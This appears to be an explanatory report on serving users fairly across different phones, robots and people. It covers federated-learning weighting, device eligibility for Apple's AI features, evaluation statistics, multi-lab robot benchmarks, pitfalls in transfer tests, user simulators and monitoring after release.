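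An adapter that is the right size for a phone may still not suit the person using it. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) finds that devices with adapters of the same size may need to change the model in different directions.

Personal layers, which each phone trains for its owner and never sends to the server, can handle such differences. In the example, the shared value could stay at 3 while slow phones add 7 and fast phones subtract 3, which gives everyone the right answer. But a phone has to do some training to learn its correction, and if it can't, its owner gets the shared value.

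### Giving missing phones more weight

The server can also give more weight to phones that seldom report. Suppose each slow phone meets the deadline in one round out of three. A typical round then has 70 fast phones and 10 slow ones, and the plain average is 1.25. If each slow phone counts three times, the average returns to 3.

Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, points out that phones can go missing at two stages. Rules about memory, software or consent decide which phones can ever join, and then battery, connection and time of day decide which of those take part in a round. The chance that phone i contributes in round r is

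p_{i,r} = P(joins) × P(takes part in round r, if it has joined),

and the right weight is 1/p_{i,r}.

Correcting only the second stage isn't enough. Suppose half of the 30 slow phones have too little memory to join, so only five report in a typical round. If each of them counts three times, the average is about 1.8, and more rounds of training won't move it closer to 3. Each has to count six times for the average to reach 3. Morishita proves more generally that errors in the weights leave an error in the model that further training doesn't remove.

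The method assumes that the slow phones that report are similar to those that don't, and using five phones to represent 30 makes the result noisier. If the rules exclude every slow phone, p is zero and no weight can help. Developers often don't know who is missing, so Morishita also suggests matching the participating phones to known population figures, such as the share of people with old phones. The experiments used only artificial data.

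Phones are often unavailable in practice. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) examined records of when devices were charging and on Wi-Fi, and found that most devices were available less than 40% of the time. It also notes that earlier research on fairness assumed availability was unrelated to the data.

When the server has no information about which phones are slow, it can use FedProx, which penalises each group's model for moving far from the shared one. In Zanella and colleagues' tests, FedProx reduced the differences between tiers by 21%, compared with 34% for balancing the tiers.

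Even perfect weights only bring the model back to 3, which is still wrong by 7 for owners of slow phones. Max–min training would produce 5, which is wrong by 5 for everyone.

### Training several robots at once

Robots in different places can also learn together. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains one policy on several physical robots while they work. The robots' recordings go into a shared store, so this isn't federated learning.

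Four Franka arms at two sites 3 km apart learned to insert a peg into a hole. All four reached 100% success in about 2,600 seconds, roughly as fast as a single robot learning alone. Training them together therefore produced a policy that worked on all four arms but didn't speed up learning.

USER handles slow robots without setting a deadline. The robots keep moving while other computers train the policy and transfer data, so nothing has to wait for the slowest part. In a peg-insertion test, this cut training time from over 8,000 seconds to about 1,500.

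The shared store also keeps old recordings. In one experiment, a policy learned to pick up a red duck on the first day and three other objects on the second. Its success with the red duck fell from 19 out of 20 to 6 out of 10 without the first day's recordings, but was 10 out of 10 with them. Without old recordings, a fleet might similarly forget what it learned from a robot that is offline for a day.

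The team also trained one policy on two different arms, a Franka with seven joints and a cheaper ARX with six. Both arms received commands as hand positions, and the policy learned to press coloured buttons with either arm in about two hours. The target buttons' colours also differed between the arms, so success on both doesn't show whether the policy would press the right button if someone swapped the colours. This is the problem of the empty cells again. None of the experiments involved owners who wanted different things.

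### What can each phone run?

A phone too weak to train a model may also be too weak to run one. Li and colleagues asked which model each of their four phones could use to pick out biomedical terms from a short text within a time limit. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Phone | Best score within 1 second | Best score within 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15 | 0.835 | 0.859 |
| Galaxy S23 | 0.744 | 0.859 |
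| OnePlus 8 Pro | 0.719 | 0.835 |
| Redmi 9A | None (fastest takes 10 s) | None |

The right settings also differ from phone to phone. Reading a prompt with the graphics chip was 5.4 times faster than with the main processor on the OnePlus 15, but 7.4 times slower on the OnePlus 8 Pro. Specifications don't predict these differences well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 every specification but no measurements, the settings it chose broke the app's limits in 25% of easy and moderate cases and 60% of hard ones.

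Their remedy is an automated system that builds a model for one task and one phone. On new biomedical texts, a 517 MB model scored 0.828, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.652 after seeing five examples. A small model can therefore work very well for a phone's owner if its task is narrow. But each run uses two server GPUs and can take days. Li and colleagues note that Facebook's app alone runs on more than 10,000 kinds of phone and tablet.

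A general assistant loses more ability when it has to be small. In tests by Song and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 69.5% of programming problems and one with 1.5 billion solved 39.0%, both stored at about 5 bits per number. Phones typically have around 10 GB of working memory, according to *Lever* (2026), and the operating system and other apps need some of it. A larger model can sit in the phone's storage, but fetching it for every token is very slow.

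Apps can send hard requests to a server instead. This requires a connection, and the owner of a weak phone has to share more data than the owner of a strong one to get the same answer. Dividing the work between phone and server can reduce what the server sees, but the phone may then slow down the whole task. In *CORE* (2025), a Xiaomi 15 Pro took about 141 seconds to do its share of a task, while the server model took about 29 seconds, which made the whole task 4.2 times slower than the baseline.

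### Who can use Apple's assistant?

The AI features in iOS 27 require an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or a newer model on Apple's list, and take up to 8 GB of storage on some phones and up to 14 GB on others. eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Sets a New Bar for iPhones, iPads, and Macs*, which describes an earlier version with the same cut-off, lists the excluded phones as the standard iPhone 15, the 15 Plus, the iPhone 14 range and everything older. The cut-off therefore separates the cheaper iPhone 15 models from the more expensive ones.

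Having a new iPhone doesn't guarantee access to Apple's AI features. They work in 15 languages, but Hindi isn't one of them, so someone who speaks only Hindi can't use them in their own language on any iPhone. They also don't currently work on iPhones bought in mainland China. Some of the features run on Apple's servers and have daily limits, and Apple plans to charge for wider access. Since those servers handle much of the computing, the speed of older phones may not fully explain why they don't support the features.

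The same requirements apply to tools for disabled people. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, can now describe images in detail and answer questions about them, but a blind person with an iPhone 14 can't use this feature. If a company improves such a tool with feedback from its users, blind people with older phones will be missing from that data too. In Morishita's formula, their chance of joining is zero, so weighting the other users' feedback can't guarantee that it represents them.

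## How can a system be tested across users and devices?

Testers need separate results for each device and each kind of user, because an average can hide failure for some of them. Suppose an assistant succeeds 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 20% of the time for the rest. Its average success rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%,

the same as for an assistant that succeeds 87.5% of the time for everyone.

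### Measures that show uneven results

Testers can report the worst group's result, which is the lowest success rate in a list of groups. In the example this is 20%, but only if the badly served users are listed as a group. The 10th-percentile measure needs no such list. Testers sort users from lowest to highest success rate and report the rate of the user a tenth of the way up. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, used this measure for models that read product reviews.

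Both measures make a system look worse than it is when each user or device has few trials. If every user had a true success rate of 84% and tried the system ten times, the 10th-percentile user would score 70% by chance. If ten devices had the same true rate and were tested 50 times each, the worst would score about 76% on average. Testers can avoid this error by identifying the worst-scoring users or devices in one set of trials and measuring their success rate in a fresh set.

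A low score can also mean that the case is hard for any policy. Regret allows for this by comparing the policy with one fitted to the case:

regret(d, u) = J(π_{d,u}; d, u) − J(π; d, u),

where π_{d,u} is the best policy anyone has trained for device d and user u. Suppose a shared policy succeeds 60% of the time on robot X and 80% on robot Y, while policies trained for each robot reach 62% and 98%. X has the lower score, but a policy of its own would gain it only 2 points, compared with 18 for Y. The drawback is that someone has to train those policies, and a poor one makes the regret look small.

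Testers should also report consistency between devices. Instability, the measure used for the five phones, counts only switches between right and wrong answers. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a flip rate that also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. For each question, the flip rate is 1 minus the share of settings that produce the most common answer. In one example, a model had to choose which trait a boy had inherited. The right answer was his height, but the model picked his scar when stored at 8 bits and his intelligence in two 16-bit formats. All three answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 1 − 2/3, or 33%.

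### How many trials does a test need?

With SPACE, the policy moved the box in 84% of 50 trials on the second Franka arm. A standard 95% range for the true rate is the Wilson interval,

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. Here it runs from 71.5% to 91.7%.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials, and estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,300. Comparing two policies also takes many trials. A tester needs about 260 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 84% and 74%. Splat2Act's comparison on the black table was therefore inconclusive, with 6 successes in 18 trials against 4 in 18.

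Ruling out rare accidents takes even more testing. After n trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 50 such trials, the rate could still be as high as 6%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an accident.

Testing 10 devices with 50 users, at 50 trials per combination, takes 25,000 trials, or 833 hours at two minutes each. *Physical AI* lists scene resets, manual scoring, and differences between sites and days among the main limits on real-robot tests.

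The survey also recommends deciding in advance when to stop a test. If a tester compares two equally good policies, checks the results up to ten times, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, they will report a false difference about 19% of the time.

To save time on resets, *ScaleEvals* (2026) has a robot keep playing with five to seven objects inside acrylic barriers. The barriers keep the objects within its reach, so nobody has to put them back after each attempt. But each attempt starts where the last one ended. If a cup rolls into a corner, that may cause several failures in a row, so 50 such attempts may be less informative than 50 trials with resets.

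### Testing fewer combinations

A statistical model can estimate combinations that nobody has tested. A simple one gives every device and every user a single number:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b_d + c_u,

where p is the chance of success, b_d is the effect of the device and c_u the effect of the user. Say Ana succeeds 90% of the time on phone 1 and 80% on phone 2, so her odds fall from 9 to 4. If Ben succeeds 70% of the time on phone 1, the model multiplies his odds of 2.33 by 4/9 and predicts 51% on phone 2.

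With this model, each of the 50 users could try two of the ten devices, ten times each, for a total of 1,000 trials instead of 25,000. Each device would still get 100 trials, but each user would get only 20, so the estimates for individual users would be rough. The testers also have to assign the devices, since otherwise the model can't separate the device's effect from the user's.

Testing only some combinations of users and devices relies on the assumption that a device affects all users alike. If Ben speaks quietly and phone 2 has a weak microphone, his true success rate there might be 20%, and the model would not predict this. Testers can check the assumption by testing some extra combinations, chosen at random, and comparing the results with the predictions.

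Another method pulls each uncertain result towards the average. Suppose devices average 84%, with a typical spread of 10 points, and a new device succeeds in 3 of 5 trials. The best estimate gives the device's own 60% a weight of

5 / (5 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 0.1²) = 0.27,

and the average the remaining 0.73, which gives 77.5%. This is sensible if the new device resembles the others. If it has a faulty camera, the method makes the fault look milder, and a search for the worst-served device may overlook it.

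### Tests across many laboratories

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), seven universities shared the testing. All used DROID's set-up, a Franka arm on a movable table. A server assigned two of seven policies to a tester, who chose a task, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions and said which did better. The testers didn't know which policies they were running.

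The project collected 612 such comparisons. To check the ranking from these pairs, testers also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in total. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all the runs better than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. The check somewhat favours the pairwise ranking, because the pairs came from the same tasks and scenes as the full set of runs, while the conventional test used different ones.

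RoboArena used one type of robot, and Atreya and colleagues point out that its free choice of tasks makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four types of robot at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In 41 days they made 5,699 comparisons of policies that had not been trained for the specific task.

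They also fine-tuned five policies on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then ran 25 trials per task. Each robot had its own five tasks:

| Policy | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka | YAM (two arms) | G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
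| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

GR00T N1.7 had the highest success rate on the SO-101 and the lowest on the YAM. To measure agreement between robots, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the policies by partial progress on each robot and computed Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.24, close to the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Without the humanoid, on which no policy finished a task, W rises to 0.51. So a policy's rank on one robot was a poor predictor of its rank on the others, though the tasks also differed between robots.

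An average also hid differences between the general-purpose AI models in the study. In paired runs, these models made on average 5.3 points more progress than the vision-language-action policies, but Claude Opus 5.5 led the policies by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 trailed them by 7.5.

Where a test takes place can matter too. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites at random into two halves, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of models on the Franka and the YAM, but only 59% on the SO-101, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Repeating a test under standard conditions doesn't reveal this problem. *RoboDojo* (2026) ran its 18 real-world tasks three times, and overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. The overall score is therefore repeatable under its own protocol, but it could still differ at another site.

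Both projects use models that share information between tasks. RoboColosseum gives each policy an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets

P(success) = σ(θ − β).

Only two policies tried each task in the comparisons, so its difficulty would be very uncertain from the results alone. The model also uses a tester's difficulty rating from 1 to 10. The model assumes that a task that is hard for one policy is hard for all, which the fine-tuning results contradict. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer on the Franka in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of trials.

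RoboArena's model relaxes that assumption. It sorts tasks into hidden types and adjusts each policy's ability for each type:

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t σ(θ_A + ψ_{A,t} − τ_t)[1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_{B,t} − τ_t)].

Here ν_t is the share of tasks of type t, τ_t is their difficulty, and ψ_{A,t} is policy A's adjustment. The drawback of the extra flexibility is that the model has more numbers to estimate from the same comparisons.

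RoboColosseum ranks models in fewer trials by favouring pairs for which one more comparison would reduce uncertainty the most. If two pairs are equally variable, and testers have compared one pair 4 times and the other 100 times, it is about 100 times as likely to choose the first. This method reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000. It ranks the models efficiently, but it doesn't search for users or devices that any of them serve badly.

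### How a test can mislead

A test of transfer is unreliable if data from the target robot or user has leaked into the training set. The DROID dataset contains data from the Franka arm, so that arm is not new to a model trained on DROID, and a "new" user may be an existing user with a second account. This matters for all three kinds of transfer test: a known robot with a new task, a slightly changed robot and an entirely new robot.

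*Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, a preprint posted in July 2026, describes eleven errors from one research programme on transfer between robot bodies. The programme worked mostly in simulation, so the cases show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

If a robot's recordings are split frame by frame, nearly identical neighbouring frames can end up in both the training and test sets. In one case of this leakage, a model seemed to explain 46% of the variation in a robot's actions. The figure fell to 19% when the researchers put each whole recording in either the training set or the test set.

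A model can seem to have learned about a robot's body when it has only picked up differences in how the images look. The programme could identify five robots perfectly from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. It could do the same from the raw images shrunk to eight by eight pixels, because the recordings came from different laboratories and the background was enough to distinguish the robots.

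A claim can also look strong because nobody compared it with a simple alternative. Knowing only whether a robot was an arm predicted how much it would gain from transfer at least as well (rank correlation 0.83) as a detailed description of its body (0.76). In another case, spreading a fixed amount of data over more robots gave no benefit, which suggests that the apparent gain from training on more kinds of robot came from having more data. OmniAct's scaling result has the same ambiguity.

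Counting repeated runs as separate cases makes a result look more certain than it is. The programme tested 42 pairs of robots three times each and at first treated the 126 results as independent. Averaging the three runs for each pair widened the confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.58. Similarly, a thousand ratings from ten people provide evidence about only ten people.

A developer could report that an update helped the worst-served users most even when nothing had improved. If users' scores before and after the update are unrelated and equally spread, the starting score and the change have a correlation of −0.71, because the change is calculated by subtracting the starting score. The preprint describes a case of this kind with eight language models, where the observed correlation of −0.83 exactly matched the average for unrelated scores.

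The preprint proposes an automatic check that a claim must pass before publication. It compares the claim with the strongest simple alternative and counts only independent cases. Four of the programme's nine main claims passed. The check depends on someone thinking of the right alternative, so a pass doesn't prove that a claim is true.

Tuning a policy on the test robot also inflates its measured success rate. Suppose engineers try ten versions of a policy 20 times each and report the best score. If all ten have a true success rate of 50%, the best score will average about 67%. Domae and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the trials used to improve a system separately from those used to measure it.

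RoboColosseum's fine-tuning test uses demonstrations recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the trials. Its scores therefore measure how well a policy learns a task in that setup, but not whether it would work on another copy of the robot.

### The work behind a success rate

Two teams may both report 80% success on a new robot, one after an hour of set-up and the other after a month. Domae and colleagues propose an eleven-item report card that would show the difference:

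| Part of the report | Items |
|---|---|
| What moved | Original robots and setting; target robot; what they share |
| What changed | Modified components; data from the target robot; updates to the model |
| Work on the robot | Calibration and set-up; robot time, resets and repeated runs; safety stops, human interventions and recovery |
| Evidence | Evaluation trials; causes of failure |

They filled in the card for nine well-known methods or groups of methods. For three, they couldn't find enough detail about set-up in the papers or public supplements. For seven, they couldn't find counts of safety stops, interventions or recoveries, so a reader can't tell how much the people standing next to the robot contributed to its success.

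Different causes of failure need different repairs. If a robot reaches for the wrong object, it may need better training in language or vision. If it chooses a grasp it can't reach, the method has failed to allow for the new robot's body. If the object slips, the problem is the robot's contact with it.

Domae and colleagues also propose an Embodiment Adaptation Curve, which plots performance against a measure of work on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations. Say method A succeeds 60% of the time with no demonstrations and 70% with 100, while method B goes from 20% to 90%. A is better for someone who can't record any demonstrations and B is better for someone who can record 100, which a single success rate for each method wouldn't show. Most of the studies they reviewed report results for only one or a few amounts of work, which isn't enough to draw the curve.

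The curve shows only one kind of work at a time, so a system that needs ten demonstrations might also need two days of camera calibration that the curve leaves out. The same plot would suit personalisation, with the number of corrections or ratings from a user replacing the number of demonstrations. PREC's tests with 10 to 500 labels per user come close to this.

### Who can judge for a user?

Users are the best judges of whether an answer suits them, but most tests rely on someone else's judgement. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. The test measures whether a reward model gives a higher score to the answer that followed the list.

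The best result was 75.94%, for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. More importantly, the models in the main test received no information about the user, so their scores don't measure how well they use a profile. They probably beat guessing because the answers that ignored the user's wishes were also slightly worse in general. Annotators rated those answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

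Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely wishes recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the original score. With a list of the user's actual wishes, accuracy was nearly perfect. This suggests that working out what someone wants is harder than checking an answer against known wishes.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher scores produce better assistants. The rank correlation between score and assistant quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when they used it for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier tests, but with only six reward models, unrelated rankings would often correlate this strongly by chance.

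The annotators judged answers against a written list, and none of them had asked the question. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) has a similar limit. Its model judge agreed with the majority of nine graduate students 90% of the time, but the judge and the students worked from the same profile. Their agreement shows that they interpreted the profile similarly, and the profile may still be wrong about the person.

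Outside judges don't always agree on what counts as good personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325. On average, they found personalised answers only marginally better than generic ones, and worse for some open models.

Even actual users do not always judge answers consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their choices between the same answers after three days. When people had called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were too inconsistent to use for testing models, so the test kept only the "much better" choices. This makes it more reliable but also easier, because it leaves out the close calls.

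Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict a person. Suppose each choice matches the person's stable preference with probability c, independently each time. The chance that two choices agree is

c² + (1 − c)².

If people repeat 68% of their choices, c is 80%, and a model that knew their preferences perfectly would still predict only 80% of choices. The 65 to 70% accuracy of Meta Reward Modeling on real people's choices could therefore be fairly close to the limit or far below it, and only repeated questions to the same people would show which. (People who remember their first choice will seem more consistent than they are.)

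### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Simulated users are useful for quick comparisons, but they tend to make an assistant look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The participants played customers who wanted to book flights or return goods, and the same AI agent served everyone. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

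The simulated users were easier for the agent to serve than people were. They gave all the details at once and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Four models built specially to imitate people instead lowered the agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

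Simulated judges were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task. The benchmark's automatic check often disagreed with people too. Of the conversations it marked as failed, people considered 71% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

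*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users give inaccurate estimates of how well an agent works for real people and obscure differences between demographic groups. A developer who used these tests to look for the worst-served group could therefore miss it.

A realistic simulated person also needs stable preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model's stated preferences can depend on how the question is asked. People's answers can vary in this way too, so the study recommends checking whether models are less consistent than the people they replace.

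The choice of simulator matters even more when developers also train the assistant with it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers commonly train assistants with language models that play the user. If the same simulator is then used for testing, the assistant will score well for any habit that works on the simulator, even if it annoys people.

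Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators and a smaller, varied set with people. Results from the smaller set can also be used to correct the simulated results. For example, an assistant might succeed 78% of the time with simulated users across all tasks. If, on 40 randomly chosen tasks, it succeeds 76% of the time with simulated users and 62% with real ones, subtracting the 14-point difference from 78% gives an estimated success rate of 64% with real users. The correction works only for people like those who did the smaller set. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they acted out someone else's problem.

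### Monitoring after release

No test covers every home, phone and user, so developers also need to detect failures while a system is in use. Agia developed a robot monitor that needs no recordings of failures. Its first part compares a policy's successive chunks of actions where they overlap and raises an alarm if they conflict too much.

A robot can also fail when its plans agree fully, for example by waiting in front of a closed door. The second part therefore uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is making progress. Neither part would detect that Ben's pan is in the wrong cupboard, because the robot moves smoothly and finishes what it planned to do. To catch that mistake, the company needs a record of what Ben does next.

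Companies can track corrections, repeated requests and emergency stops for each device and group of users. Suppose a service handles 1,000 tasks a day, and a software update cuts the success rate from 90% to 60% for 2% of users. The overall rate drops by only 0.6 points, which would take about 20 days of data to detect reliably. But the affected group accounts for 20 tasks a day, and its 30-point drop would usually show up within a day.

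Watching many groups creates false alarms. With 500 combinations of device and user type, a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 25 false alarms a day. Developers can use a stricter threshold for each group or require a second day of poor results, but either makes detection slower. User reports can help, as they did when Anthropic was looking for server faults that its own tests had missed.

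Monitoring misses people who give up on a system. In the example at the start of this section, suppose half of the badly served users stop using the assistant. The average success rate rises from 87.5% to 91%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. Developers can detect this by tracking how many people in each group leave and asking some of them why.
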